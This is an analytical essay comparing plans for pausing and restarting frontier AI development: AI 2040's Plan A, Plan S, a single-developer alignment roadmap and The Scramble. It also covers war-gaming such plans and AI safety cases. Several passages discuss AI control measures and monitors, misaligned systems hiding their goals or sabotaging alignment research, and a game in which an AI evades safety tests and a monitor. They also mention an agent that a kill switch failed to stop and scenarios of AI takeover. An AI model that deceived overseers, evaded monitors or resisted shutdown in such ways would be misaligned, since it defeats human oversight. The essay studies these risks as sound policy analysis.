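- The capability level at which developers stop and check. They need a test for it that they can run before they pass it.
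- The evidence that permits the next step. Without this, the people who want to continue can decide afterwards what was enough.
- Who may develop frontier AI, whether one company, several, or a national or international project.
- How everyone else verifies what the developers are doing.
- What AI systems may do in alignment research. They could speed it up enormously, but a misaligned system could sabotage it.
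- How people share the power and income that AI brings. A government that expects to lose both has little reason to keep to the plan.
- What triggers a retreat, and who can order one.

These decisions depend on each other. The later a developer stops, the more its AI systems can help with research, but the more dangerous and harder to control they are.

Some decisions also need more than one answer, such as when to review risks and who can call a pause. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that a national AI project report on its risks at regular intervals, when its compute passes set thresholds, and when someone detects a worrying capability. A system might hide a capability from its testers, but the project would still have to report on schedule. Either technical staff or the leadership could start an emergency pause. She also wants the project to plan from the beginning for what happens if it succeeds.

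### The deal in Plan A

The most detailed plan so far is *AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project released on 9 July 2026. Its six named authors are Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean, Brendan Halstead, Eli Lifland, Ryan Greenblatt and Daniel Kokotajlo. They wrote it as a year-by-year story, which Lawfare describes as an example of scenario scrutiny. In the story, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

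Kokotajlo gave four principles behind the plan in a July interview, 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*:

- Buy time by prohibiting intelligence explosions.
- Make AI research transparent. Companies would publish their training methods, architectures and alignment techniques, while customers' conversations stayed private.
- Spread AI widely, so that several companies in several countries reach about the same level.
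- Make progress reversible, by destroying the computing power built since the deal if the deal breaks down.

In *A short summary of AI 2040*, the deal starts crudely. Countries declare their compute and stop all new training, probably with checks that data centres only run existing models. After long negotiations, training resumes under a joint regulatory regime. *Total research transparency would be nice* also describes a rushed stopgap deal that develops into a sturdier one. Plan A therefore contains a complete pause and restart several years before its better-known pause in the mid-2030s. That early restart depends on whether the governments can monitor each other and doesn't require anyone to have solved alignment.

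To make monitoring possible, the two governments would take joint control of the supply of new chips, trace the existing ones and move them to licensed data centres. Astral Codex Ten reports an estimate that they could find 98.5 per cent of existing chips. The monitoring technology would take one or two years to prepare, so a stopgap is needed. The technology would be cheap by the industry's standards. 80,000 Hours estimates that the initial hardware would cost single-digit billions of dollars and that monitoring would add 0.1 to 1 per cent to the cost of each new data centre.

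Scott Alexander thinks China might agree because it shares American fears about AI and is losing the race, so an enforced tie would improve its position. The United States has a reason to refuse, because a tie would end its lead. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it.

Transparency also carries risks. A reader of *AI 2040* objected that if researchers can publish freely, one of them will probably publish an algorithm efficient enough to train superhuman AI on modest hardware, and wanted legal limits on sharing such knowledge. One of the plan's authors replied that restricting speech would make it harder for the public to assess risks and safety cases, but was open to a stricter version if there were the political will for it. Both are right about the drawbacks, but the objection is especially serious for Plan A because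 its inspectors look for large collections of chips and would struggle to find a small one.

### The pause at expert level

From the early 2030s, the United States and China raise a shared ceiling on AI capabilities. They stop in the mid-2030s, when AI systems are about as good as the top human experts. Kokotajlo argues that people can still judge the work at this level. If an AI system does something suspicious, a human expert can identify the correct behaviour.

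The plan relies on control, meaning measures that keep an AI system from doing harm even if it is trying to, so it doesn't depend on these systems being aligned when they arrive. Alexander describes data centres where outside connections are so slow that copying a model out would take decades, and where guards search people for USB drives. He says these measures would not contain a superintelligence.

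Kokotajlo's strategy for getting from there to alignment has four stages:

1. Developers build strong control. AI systems from other companies monitor each system at work, and still others are trained to beat the monitors so that developers can fix the gaps.
2. Researchers make the expert-level systems honest by ordinary experiment. They change the training, see what happens, study the systems' internal workings and keep their reasoning in text that people can read.
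3. Vast numbers of these systems do alignment research.
4. That research produces systems that people can understand thoroughly or even prove safe. They might not be neural networks at all.

Kokotajlo is optimistic that a couple of years and a huge investment would be enough for the second stage. The resulting systems would be honest as far as anyone could tell, but nobody could guarantee their honesty in untested situations.

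He doubts that human researchers alone could finish the job in a decade, but finds it plausible that a billion aligned systems, each thinking 100 times as fast as a person, could do it in a few years. Those systems would produce 100 billion years of thought per calendar year, and people could read almost none of it. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap*, which summarises a technical supplement to the plan, acknowledges this limit when explaining why developers shouldn't push on to smarter systems. The developers would have to hold the research back until people understood it well enough to know it was correct. As long as people insist on checking the research, progress will depend much more on how much they can check than on the number of AI researchers.

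The move from the second stage to the third is probably the weakest point in the strategy, because that is where people start to rely on the systems' honesty. According to Kokotajlo, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute expect the plan to fail before then, because they think the people in charge will approve a system that only seems aligned. He concedes that a clever misaligned system might hide its goals until it no longer needed to, but he answers that researchers could examine a system's internal workings and confirm that it was not plotting. Without an agreed way to tell whether such an examination is complete, however, this evidence may not be available when the plan requires it.

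### When would the pause end?

Plan A lets the pause continue indefinitely if alignment remains unsolved, so nobody has to build superintelligence by 2040. Kokotajlo says that people in the story build it because they have solved the relevant problems, and that they could otherwise have kept delaying.

Alexander's condition is that people hand authority to AI systems once they are "very certain" that the systems are fully aligned. Like Barnett and Scher's "justified confidence", this does not specify who must be certain or on what grounds. The plan does set the right default, because the ceiling stays where it is unless both governments agree to change it.

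However, even if the plan allows officials to wait for a solution, they may not be able to. Alexander wants the work finished within a decade or two because he expects the deal to fall apart eventually. Officials who still had no solution in 2045 would know this, and might persuade themselves that weaker evidence was good enough. The world also wouldn't be especially safe in the meantime, because it would depend on a huge population of expert-level AI systems whose honesty nobody had proved.

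Alexander separates two decisions at the end of the pause. The first is to give aligned AI systems the final say over things like nuclear weapons, while presidents and party leaders continue to make policy. The second is to start building superintelligence, which requires a stronger proof of alignment. His story puts both around 2040, but he says this is only for narrative flow. He would let the AI systems take until 2100 if they wanted that long to be sure.

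People would therefore make the first decision and largely leave the second to AI systems. In practice, the condition for building superintelligence would be that people had trusted the right systems earlier. Those systems would need good judgement about values as well as technical skill. One *AI 2040* author accepts that making AI systems competent at philosophy may be very difficult, and wishes the team had thought about it more carefully.

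### Income, power and retreat

In Plan A, the American economy is growing by about 85 per cent a year by 2032–33, and countries agree to limit growth to one doubling a year. A shared limit matters because differences in growth rates compound. Alexander calculates that if the two economies started at the same size, and the United States grew by 150 per cent a year and China by 100 per cent, the American economy would be nine times the size of China's after ten years.

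In the plan's forecast, only 8 per cent of Americans have paid work by 2036–37. The rest live on a citizens' dividend, which starts at $25,000 per person in 2033 and reaches $1.6 million in 2035, after adjusting for falling prices. Forecasts this precise deserve little trust, but the plan does specify who would receive the money, which a proposal that only limits compute does not.

Sharing power is harder. Kokotajlo worries that governments will have less reason to care about citizens who contribute nothing to the economy or the army. His main remedies are competition among many AI companies and published training methods, so that outsiders can look for hidden loyalties in the AIs. These should help prevent a secret takeover, but they would do less to protect citizens whose government openly stopped listening to them.

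The growth also makes switching the systems off more disruptive each year. If researchers discovered in 2037 that the expert-level systems were deceiving them, shutting them down would stop most of the economy, so a government might look for reasons to doubt the discovery. Kokotajlo expects several halts on the way to superintelligence, some of which would mean restarting a training run with a different design. Halting a training run would be fairly easy, but withdrawing a billion AI workers would be harder.

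### The authors' odds

According to 80,000 Hours, Plan A's authors think there is a 5 to 20 per cent chance that it or something like it will happen. Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15 per cent even if it does. These figures imply a chance of about 4 to 17 per cent that the world follows something like Plan A and avoids catastrophe.

Kokotajlo still prefers Plan A because he thinks loss of control is more likely than not if the race continues. But 15 per cent is close to the odds in Russian roulette, a comparison 80,000 Hours also makes, and above the 10 per cent that Scher and colleagues reject. The figure covers everything that could go wrong under the plan, including a collapse of the deal, so it doesn't measure the danger of the final step alone. Even Plan A's lead advocate, then, would not claim that following it makes AI safe.

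### Plan S

The same team sketched several alternatives. The strictest, Plan S, stands for "shut it all down". An author of *AI 2040* wrote that the team considers it a serious proposal that "might even be better than Plan A".

The sketch of Plan S has no definite ending, which its writer said was deliberate. *A short summary of AI 2040* predicts that a complete shutdown would collapse within years or decades and that the race would then resume, perhaps with worse relations between governments. It also warns that the longer a shutdown lasts, the more likely it is that somebody will develop superintelligence in secret.

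The first worry also applies to Plan A, since its deal has to survive for more than ten years. The second applies mainly to Plan S, because a secret project with smuggled chips would have no competition, so even slow progress could put it ahead of everyone else. Under Plan A, such a project would compete with huge legal projects and would probably fall behind.

A plan also has to settle how to use the time a shutdown provides. One reader suggested using it to make people more intelligent. The author replied that greatly raising the whole world's intelligence would be almost impossible within 30 years and unlikely within 60. Enhancing a small group might be feasible sooner, but some of them might race to build superintelligence and get there faster. The author thought the world could prepare in other ways, such as through better public understanding or reliable lie detectors. Another reader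 preferred to restrict compute heavily and let algorithms improve slowly, and guessed that this would gain 15 to 30 years in many cases.

These suggestions for how to use a shutdown are reasonable, but none is a condition for ending one. Plan S allows nobody to build frontier AI, which is all it has to settle if the shutdown is meant to be permanent. If the shutdown is likely to collapse, as its critics believe, its supporters need to decide what they want to have finished by then.

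### Plans for a single developer

Both of these plans need governments to agree, but Redwood Research's *Planning for extreme AI risks* is a playbook for one imaginary developer, Magma. It plans only as far as certain outcomes, such as AI systems taking over Magma's development and safety work so that its human researchers can retire, or the frontier developers coordinating a long pause. Restarting after that pause would therefore require another plan.

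The alignment roadmap that accompanies *AI 2040* is also mostly for a single developer. It assumes Plan C, in which a responsible company leads its rivals by one to twelve months and spends most of that lead on safety. The roadmap is labelled a very rough draft, but it is more exact than the other plans about when to stop.

In the roadmap, the company begins preparing now. The second phase starts when AI systems roughly triple the speed of AI research labour, because by then they may be capable enough to scheme against their developers and to help substantially with safety. The pause starts at "Min-H" (minimum handoff), the level at which a system would be capable enough to run AI development and safety research if it were also aligned and had some extra training in safety work. The pause ends when the company hands over management of that work to AI.

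The company would wait until Min-H to pause because stronger systems do more useful safety research. The roadmap sets a second level, "Max-C", at the most capable system the company can still control. The plan works best if Min-H is below Max-C, because the company can then pause with useful systems under its control. If Min-H is higher, the company has to choose between stopping with systems that can't yet take over the research and continuing with systems it may not be able to contain. The roadmap leans toward continuing, accepting some risk of losing control in exchange for more time later. It's far from obvious that the rest of the world would accept that risk.

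The plan also partly replaces a safety condition with a deadline. The company should hand over to AI systems when alignment "looks robust enough", but it has to do so before its rivals catch up, and it must keep some of its lead for those systems to use afterwards. With a six-month lead and two months in reserve, the pause could last four months, but Kokotajlo thinks solving alignment will probably take more than a year. The roadmap describes a takeover by misaligned AI as arguably the most likely result.

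The paper does offer the company alternatives. It could stop and let its rivals overtake it, then give them whatever safety methods it had found. It could also try to emulate human brains on computers, so that people could think as fast as AI systems, but that might take three to five years even with enormous investment, and seems almost hopeless for a company with a lead of only a few months. The paper predicts that real companies would behave less sensibly than this. A company would probably keep training better systems until people could no longer follow the work, and the handover would happen without anyone deciding on it.

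### The Scramble

*The Scramble*, a post from September 2026, starts with a president who has just become alarmed about superintelligence. Its author expects the next few weeks to resemble the Cuban Missile Crisis, when about fifteen people made the main decisions in thirteen days. A treaty would be far too slow, since the Non-Proliferation Treaty took three years to negotiate and two more to take effect.

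The author therefore separates a quick deal from a lasting one. After a scramble of two to four weeks, an interim deal gains about three months by delaying any training run that could produce a system able to improve itself. Governments rely on spies, satellites and inspectors during this time because they don't yet trust new monitoring technology, which they develop at great expense. The lasting deal then includes all nations and reliably prevents uncontrollable AI. The final step is safe superintelligence, but only "if we want it".

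A three-month pause should fit within the American lead, since the author guesses that China would need 10 to 14 months to reach the point where the United States had stopped. But three months is very little time to build a durable agreement. American officials needed more than three years to produce a policy on gain-of-function research alone.

*The Scramble* asks whether anyone can describe the durable deal well enough to know when it has arrived. Without such a description, a government could announce success when the three months ran out, whatever the state of the inspections. It is hard to observe directly whether something has been "reliably prevented." As a partial test, each country could hide a few small clusters of chips and see whether the other's inspectors found them. If the inspectors missed half, the interim limits would stay. The test would cost little, but finding planted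 clusters would not prove that inspectors could find a well-funded secret project.

The post also asks what should end the pacing, who should sign off, and how to keep the decision away from people who would gain from resuming or from never resuming. It says a president would need answers to these questions but doesn't offer any. That is forgivable in a plan for the first few weeks. But the people who sign the interim deal will be in a hurry, and if the deal has no rule for what happens after three months, the side that wants to resume can just wait until then.

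### Which decisions do the plans settle?

Plan A settles the most, but all four plans in the table are vague about the evidence that would justify moving on to superhuman AI. They are more definite about where to stop, perhaps because developers can measure capability more easily than alignment.

| Decision | Plan A | Plan S | Alignment roadmap (Plan C) | *The Scramble* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level at which to stop | Settled: top human experts | Settled: stop at once | Settled: Min-H | Partly: before AI can improve itself, but how to recognise that point is open |
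| Evidence for the next step | Partly: people must be "very certain" of alignment | Open | Partly: alignment must look "robust enough" before rivals catch up | Open |
| Who may develop | Settled: several companies in several countries | Settled: nobody | Assumed: one responsible company in the lead | Partly: companies that sign a charter |
| How others verify it | Settled: published research and mutual inspection | Partly: secret projects could escape detection | Open | Settled for the interim deal, open for the durable one |
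| What AI systems may do in alignment research | Settled, stage by stage | Open | Settled: nearly everything after the handover | Open |
| Sharing power and income | Income settled, power partly | Mostly put off | Open | Open |
| What triggers a retreat | Settled if the deal collapses | Does not arise while the shutdown holds | Partly: the company may let rivals overtake it | Open |

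## How could a transition plan be war-gamed, and what have such games shown?

The people who write a transition plan decide what every government, company and AI system in it does, so a plan can look sound only because nobody in it lies, panics or loses an election at the wrong moment. In a war game, other people make some of those decisions. *Architects of Our Own Demise* made a "thoroughly war-gamed" plan a condition for restarting but did not specify what kind of game would count, and different methods expose different flaws.

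### Four ways to rehearse a plan

Scenario scrutiny needs the fewest resources of any method, since it takes only an author. *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* (Turner and Kokotajlo, 2025) lists six kinds of weakness it can expose. Writing the story may show that a proposal is little more than an appeal to values nobody opposes, such as "democratic" development of AI. It may also reveal a bad analogy with earlier technologies, a goal with no plan for what comes after it (such as beating China), an assumption that some party will ignore its own incentives, or an inconsistency. The sixth weakness is missing the main problem, which Turner and Kokotajlo illustrate with legal liability for AI companies. In their story, a company must choose between continuing with a possibly misaligned system and losing its lead to a rival two months behind, and liability does not help it choose.

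Using the method led them to change their own plan. They wanted the United States and China to agree to a pause before either had an AI that could outperform the best programmers, but realised that much of the technology for verifying such a deal did not exist. So they added a crash programme, earlier in the story, to develop it.

Turner and Kokotajlo accept that a plausible story is not enough to show a policy is good. They suggest asking at each step whether every party has already done everything that serves its interests. That helps, but someone who overlooked a trick when writing the plan will probably overlook it again when writing the story.

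In a tabletop exercise, a facilitator presents a crisis to officials or experts, who discuss what they would do. This is a good way to find gaps in authority, such as two agencies each thinking the other could order a halt. But the facilitator usually decides how events develop, so nobody is trying to exploit the gaps.

A free-play war game adds an opposing team that chooses its own moves and tries to win. The team playing an AI developer might split a large training run among several data centres, each just small enough to escape inspection. A plan's author may not have thought of this, and people in a discussion have little reason to look for it. A war game's weakness is that an umpire has to decide whether the trick works.

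Live drills test procedures on real equipment. Staff at a data centre receive an order to shut it down, and an observer measures how long the last chip takes to stop. The drill might show that the night shift lacks the right passwords or that a backup system restarts the machines. OpenAI's September incident involved this kind of flaw, since the automatic stop failed. Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout* also mentions a startup that paused testing after a kill switch failed to stop an agent. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) recommends that developers write escalation procedures and practise them regularly. It also found no clear threshold for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. A shutdown drill would not reveal that problem, because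 it starts after somebody has decided to give the order.

Drills can also be dangerous, because people may mistake them for real events. In November 1979, American air-defence aircraft took off in response to a missile attack that was only part of a recorded exercise. Eurasia Review's *A Simulated War Must Never Become A Real Military Order* recounts that checks exposed the error in less than six minutes. A false report that a rival had broken an AI agreement might take much longer to correct, so exercise messages need labels that stay attached when someone forwards them.

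### A worked example

In one possible game, an international compute limit has held for several years and the signatories are about to raise it under a transition plan. Sixteen players form four teams, representing the American government, the Chinese government, an AI developer and the inspectorate that monitors the agreement. Four umpires run the game, which lasts a day and has four moves, each representing six months.

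Every team has private aims. The governments want to stay in power, the developer wants to release its model before a competitor does, and the inspectorate wants to be right without losing its funding. Before play starts, the umpires draw sealed cards that decide hidden facts, such as whether a suspicious building contains AI chips. In each move, the teams write their orders in secret. The umpires work out the results using odds they published in advance, and tell each team only what it could realistically know.

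| Move | What the plan schedules | Surprise | What the move tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The limit rises by a quarter | An audit finds 40 hours of computing that the developer cannot explain | Whether the increase goes ahead while the question is open |
| 2 | The developer trains a stronger model | Satellite images suggest a secret cluster of chips in one country | Whether inspectors get in, and what the other government does while it waits |
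| 3 | The inspectorate reviews the model's safety case | One government falls, and its successor has promised to leave the agreement | Whether the plan outlasts the people who signed it |
| 4 | The limit is due to rise again | The new model evades a monitor | Whether anyone orders a halt, and whether the developer obeys |

When a government changes in the game, new players who have not seen the earlier moves should take over its team, because real ministers also inherit agreements they did not negotiate.

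The organisers have to write down beforehand what counts as failure, because otherwise they could dismiss a result they dislike as only a learning experience. In this example, a play fails if the developer trains above the limit without permission, if a halt that the plan requires takes more than 14 days, or if a decision falls due and nobody has the authority to make it. It also fails if the teams halt work more than once because of false alarms, which the umpires can recognise from the sealed cards. Without this last condition, the players could pass by stopping whenever anything looked odd, and no real government would follow such a plan for long.

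In one possible play, the developer blames the missing 40 hours on a faulty clock, and the inspectorate asks for a month to investigate. The American team, which faces an election, points out that the plan lets inspectors block an increase if they find a violation, but not if they only have doubts. The limit rises on schedule. In the last move, the umpires reveal that the 40 hours were used for an unauthorised training run, and that the resulting model now helps monitor other models.

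Freezing the limit while an audit question remains open could fix this. But the game would have to be played again, because the freeze gives a government that is behind in the race a reason to raise one audit question after another. A second version might set a deadline for each investigation and require the inspectorate, not a rival government, to open it.

### How many plays?

A fatal branch is a chain of decisions that ends in failure. If it occurs in a share *p* of plays, and the plays are independent, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* plays is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. Twenty plays would give about an 88 per cent chance (1 − 0.9^20) of seeing a branch that occurs in 10 per cent of plays, but only about an 18 per cent chance (1 − 0.99^20) of seeing one that occurs in 1 per cent.

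These 20 plays all have to test the same plan. If a rule changes after the twelfth play, the first twelve provide little evidence about the new version. Twenty people playing for 20 days is 400 days of work, which costs very little compared with what governments and AI companies spend on the technology.

Independent games are harder to obtain. Suppose one way the plan can fail depends on a player thinking of a particular trick, which lawyers do in 20 per cent of games and engineers never do. If the organisers recruit ten groups of lawyers and ten of engineers, they have an 89 per cent chance of seeing the trick. If they recruit all twenty groups from one profession, without knowing which one matters, the chance falls to 49 per cent. Another hundred games with the same profession would barely raise it.

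AI exercises are vulnerable to blind spots that their players share. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) lists the players in four runs of an exercise at RAND, an American research organisation. Analysts from RAND and similar bodies filled 33 of the 50 places, and current or former government officials filled the other 17, 11 of them in a single run. The organisers found some players through recommendations from people they had already invited. That is a sensible way to find knowledgeable people, but many of them will have read the same papers. Using AI systems as players would make thousands of runs possible, but copies of one model would share even more blind spots than colleagues do.

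### What AI games have shown

The longest published record comes from *Intelligence Rising*, a game in which players represent states and AI companies racing to build transformative AI. It began in 2018 as a free-form exercise and gained stricter rules the next year. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws on 43 games over four years. It reports that races destabilised the simulated world and that avoiding catastrophe depended heavily on international cooperation. Players often reached international agreements, which then came under strain. Cybersecurity mattered a great deal, and unexpected crises could change the course of a game.

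The recurring trouble with agreements is the most relevant finding for a restart, because a plan has to keep working after the parties sign it. But the finding rests on what the facilitators noticed while running the games. They also designed the game around a race, so patterns that recur across 43 plays, including the importance of races, may partly reflect its rules.

RAND has run many more games. Its *"Day After" AGI Games* puts the number in the hundreds, and the published reports cover several scenarios. In a typical game, 10 to 16 people spend two hours playing senior advisers to the American president. They need no preparation, which makes it easier to recruit busy officials.

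The four runs that Smith and colleagues describe took place over two months beginning in spring 2025. Players first learned that a cyberattack of unknown origin on vehicles, robots and infrastructure had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. In the second turn, set a week later, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack and were spreading around the world.

In every run, the players' recommendations depended on whom they blamed. If China had attacked, they wanted an assertive response to deter it from acting elsewhere, perhaps around Taiwan. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks. They did not think the United States could do both. An agreement with China would therefore have to survive the days before anyone knew the cause, when it would be most useful and most fragile. Some players looked for steps that made sense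 whoever was responsible, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised. Negotiators could authorise those steps in advance.

Players in all four runs also doubted that the United States could shut down the affected systems on a wide scale. They did not know which systems were most dangerous or how to get the companies that owned them to cooperate. This is a serious problem for any transition plan that relies on shutdowns. The problem may be smaller while an AI system is still contained, because data centres for frontier AI are far fewer and easier to find than robots and vehicles. Once the AI has escaped, shutting down its original data centre might achieve little.

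In another RAND scenario, Cyber Surprise, American officials learned that a Chinese AI system was rapidly fixing the weaknesses American spies used to enter Chinese networks. Cyberattacks on the United States and Taiwan followed, and the evidence suggested, but didn't prove, that China was responsible. According to *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise*, players in the six sessions in 2025 were strikingly willing to escalate. Many wanted to sabotage the Chinese system or use their remaining access before they lost it, although they had little reliable information about what the system could do. A government that suspects another country of hiding a cluster could be in a similar position. If a transition plan gives inspectors 30 days to reach the site, it should also specify what the government that suspects a violation is allowed to do in the meantime.

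Players in RAND's games repeatedly struggled to identify an attacker. In RAND's *Infinite Potential* report on seven games about foreign influence campaigns, they could not do so quickly enough to respond, and the games exposed poor communication between federal and state officials. In another *Infinite Potential* report, on 26 games about economic disruption, players thought that adopting AI quickly could worsen unrest at home but that slowing down could let China pull ahead, and they found no easy answer. A plan that restarts development at a politically convenient moment will face both pressures.

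These results are useful for finding gaps, but they are weaker evidence of what governments would do, because players don't risk losing an election or a war. In the Robot Insurgency exercise, RAND's scenario with the rogue agents, organisers had also written both turns in advance, so the players' decisions in the first turn could not prevent the second. RAND asked players which capabilities and plans they lacked, so it is unsurprising that they named many. Rich Girven of RAND describes the aim of the games as preparedness, not prediction, which seems the right way to read them.

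The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2040*, runs games with more freedom. About 25 tabletop exercises contributed to its earlier forecast, *AI 2027*, according to a teaching guide to that forecast. Players represent governments, AI companies and the safety community, while another player controls the AI systems. A random draw determines whether the systems' goals are aligned, misaligned or a mixture.

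A participant in two of these games said the outcomes depended heavily on the starting assumptions. In a game resembling Plan A, the American government was far more competent and worried about AI than the players expected in reality. It led an international pause, and the humans won easily. In the other game, China's government had those qualities but the American government did not, and the AI systems won easily. China lacked the computing power and international influence to push a treaty through, and had nothing to offer an American government that was ahead and unwilling to stop. The game began only about nine months before superintelligence, and Kokotajlo thought China could have pushed harder for a deal early on.

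Two plays are weak evidence, and their results partly confirmed what the organisers had assumed. But they suggest that Plan A depends heavily on who is in the White House, which is a reason to test it with a reluctant American government as well as an enthusiastic one.

The game with the worried Chinese government also produced surprises that an author might have missed. The AI companies' safety tests failed because they were designed to detect blatant misbehaviour, while this AI sought power but observed some ethical limits. Missiles destroyed many of the world's data centres, so a month of production from Taiwan's chip factories became a larger share of the remaining computing power, which made the factories more important. Plan A would also destroy recently built computing power if the deal collapsed, so it should specify who would control the factories immediately afterwards.

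AI companies also conduct exercises. Ya Libnan's *AI companies plot “the day after”* (2026), a reprint of an Axios report, describes executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies preparing for a public revolt after an AI catastrophe. OpenAI confirmed that its teams discuss a range of scenarios, and Anthropic declined to comment. According to the report, the planning focuses mainly on educating members of Congress. Planning for the political aftermath may be prudent for the companies, but it does little to show whether they could prevent a catastrophe.

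### Does rehearsal help?

Some experimental evidence suggests that role-play can improve predictions. In the early 2000s, the forecasting researcher Kesten Green gave people disguised descriptions of real disputes, including a nurses' pay dispute and a hostile takeover, and asked how they had ended. People who only read the descriptions were right about 30 per cent of the time, roughly the same as guessing, and game theorists did little better. When groups, usually of students, acted out the disputes, their decisions matched the real ones about 60 per cent of the time.

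This supports playing a plan out instead of only thinking about it. But Green's disputes were small, had only a few possible endings and involved ordinary human motives. Nobody can check a game about superhuman AI against the real outcome, and a method that is wrong in 40 per cent of simple disputes cannot show that a plan is safe.

Millennium Challenge, an American military exercise held in 2002, shows how organisers can spoil a good war game. It involved about 13,500 people and cost around $250 million. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, commanded the opposing side. He sent orders by motorcycle courier so that the Americans could not intercept them, then attacked first with missiles and small boats and sank 16 warships in the simulation. The organisers restored the sunken ships. They later told his side to switch on radars that the Americans could destroy, and restricted its attacks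 on approaching aircraft. Van Riper stopped commanding in protest, and the American side won.

The organisers could justify refloating the ships, because thousands of people still had other things to practise and would have lost that chance if the exercise had ended in its first few days. They had less justification for restricting the enemy and then treating the victory as support for the new methods of fighting that the exercise was meant to test. According to the later official report, the constraints had effectively scripted the ending. In an AI game, the umpires could record a failure as soon as it happens and then reset the board, so that the players still learn from the remaining moves but nobody can count the game as a success.

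In the Crimson Contagion exercise, which ran from January to August 2019, the US health department and other agencies simulated an influenza pandemic that began in China and killed 586,000 Americans. The exercise showed that agencies disagreed about who was in charge, that money was short and that the country could not make enough protective equipment. A draft report recorded these gaps in October 2019, but many of them remained when Covid reached the United States about three months later.

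Three months was too little time to rebuild a national stockpile, so the case does not show that rehearsal is useless. British officials learned from Exercise Cygnus in October 2016 that the country's plans could not cope with a severe pandemic, yet much of the work they recommended was still unfinished when covid arrived more than three years later. A government can evidently run a good exercise, accept the findings and then do little about them. A restart condition could prevent this, because governments can keep a compute limit where it is until the problems found in an exercise are fixed, whereas they cannot delay a pandemic.

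### Can anyone play a superintelligence?

The main objection to war-gaming this transition is that no human player can anticipate what a superintelligence would do. If a player could find its best moves, the system would not be superhuman. A plan that survives a hundred games has therefore been tested only against human opponents.

This is a valid reason not to trust a pass. Even opponents without superhuman intelligence can do something the players never considered. Admiral Chester Nimitz recalled that games at the Naval War College had anticipated everything in the Pacific war except the kamikaze attacks, though he probably overstated how much they had anticipated.

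However, the objection does not apply when a plan fails in a game. If a human playing the AI can talk a government into ignoring an alarm, a more capable system presumably could too. Many failures also don't require a clever AI. A president may refuse to delay a popular product, an inspector may fear losing her job, or two agencies may each wait for the other to act. Games can test these human institutions, which would have to work however intelligent the system was.

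Umpires can give the AI player advantages such as extra time, more staff and access to the other teams' private messages. In the AI Futures games, the AI systems were very persuasive and exploited every quarrel between the humans, but the participant who described the games was unsure whether real systems would be so persuasive. Because the result depends on what the umpire assumes about this, the organisers should play some games with a highly persuasive AI and others with a less persuasive one. If the plan fails only against the highly persuasive AI, it relies on real systems being less persuasive than that.

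The objection is also weaker for the early stages of a restart. Human experts could do a fairly good job of playing a system at the level where Plan A pauses, although a small group of them could not imitate its speed or its millions of copies. A game about the step beyond that level would be much less informative.

### What "war-gamed" could mean

Emergency planning for American nuclear plants offers a model for a condition that outsiders could check. Plant operators and local authorities hold a full exercise every two years, and federal officials evaluate it. If they find a flaw that casts serious doubt on whether the authorities could protect the public, those authorities normally have 120 days to correct it. An AI agreement could require something similar before a restart:

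- The signatories fix the text of the plan, and an organisation with no stake in restarting runs the games.
- It recruits players separately in several countries and professions, and includes officials who would hold the real jobs.
- The opposing teams may do anything their real counterparts could do. If the umpires reset the game, they record a failure first.
- The organisation writes the failure rule in advance, chooses surprises that the plan's authors have not seen, and reports every play to all the signatories.
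- The final version of the plan gets through 20 consecutive plays without a failure.
- Data centres pass unannounced shutdown drills within a stated time.

Requiring 20 games is a compromise between passing flawed plans and failing good ones. A plan with a fatal branch that comes up in one game out of ten would still pass about 12 per cent of the time. If players ruin 5 per cent of games through mistakes that real officials would not make, even a perfect plan would pass only about 36 per cent of the time. The organisers could let a panel excuse such failures, but the panel would come under the same pressure as the organisers of Millennium Challenge. It would be better to repair the plan or brief the players properly, then play another 20 games. That would take a few hundred more days of work, but it would be worth it to avoid arguing over which failures to excuse.

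Publishing a war game in full would help outsiders find mistakes, but it would also show a cheating government where the plan was weak. The organisation could publish the rules and the number of failures, and share the details only with the signatories. A government that distrusted the result could send its own people to play the opposing side.

A pass should also expire, perhaps after two years as with the nuclear exercises, because the officials who practised the halt may have left by the time somebody needs to order one. It should expire sooner if the plan changes or a major signatory gets a new government.

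## What would a safety case for proceeding have to contain?

Even 20 successful war games would not show whether the monitors in a transition plan work, because the umpires decide that as part of the game. The people who want to restart would have to show separately, in a safety case, that the monitors work.

### From reactors to AI

In a safety case, a company has to explain why its plant is safe enough, and the regulator looks for flaws in the explanation. Regulators often write detailed rules instead and check whether companies follow them. Safety cases suit new technology, because regulators may not yet know what rules to write. Britain's nuclear inspectors developed the approach in the decades after a reactor caught fire at Windscale in 1957. After explosions on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, Lord Cullen, who led the inquiry, recommended a safety case for every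 offshore installation, and Britain passed regulations requiring one in 1992. Aircraft manufacturers make a similar argument when they ask a regulator to certify a design.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl et al., 2024) applies the idea to AI and argues that developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop (which includes training) and to deploy. "Safe enough" here means that the system poses no unacceptable risk, so completing a safety case requires deciding how much risk to accept.

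A safety case starts with a top claim, which should specify a setting and a risk limit. For a restart, the claim might be that three named developers can train models with a quarter more compute, at inspected sites, for 12 months, with less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe. The claim also needs to define "catastrophe". OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. A restart case would have to add irreversible loss of control, which might not hurt anyone immediately.

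The authors then divide the top claim into sub-claims and give evidence for each. They also list the objections that would defeat each sub-claim, which safety engineers call defeaters. Here are some that a restart case might include:

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Objection that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Training does not reward deception | Reviews of training tasks, and of behaviour in earlier runs | The graders overlook some ways of cheating |
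| Monitors catch attempts to escape | Staged attempts by the strongest models available | The next model will try something nobody staged |
| Nobody can steal the models | Break-in attempts by hired experts | A foreign government has more time and money than the experts had |
| Staff can stop a run within an hour | Unannounced drills | Every drill took place during office hours |
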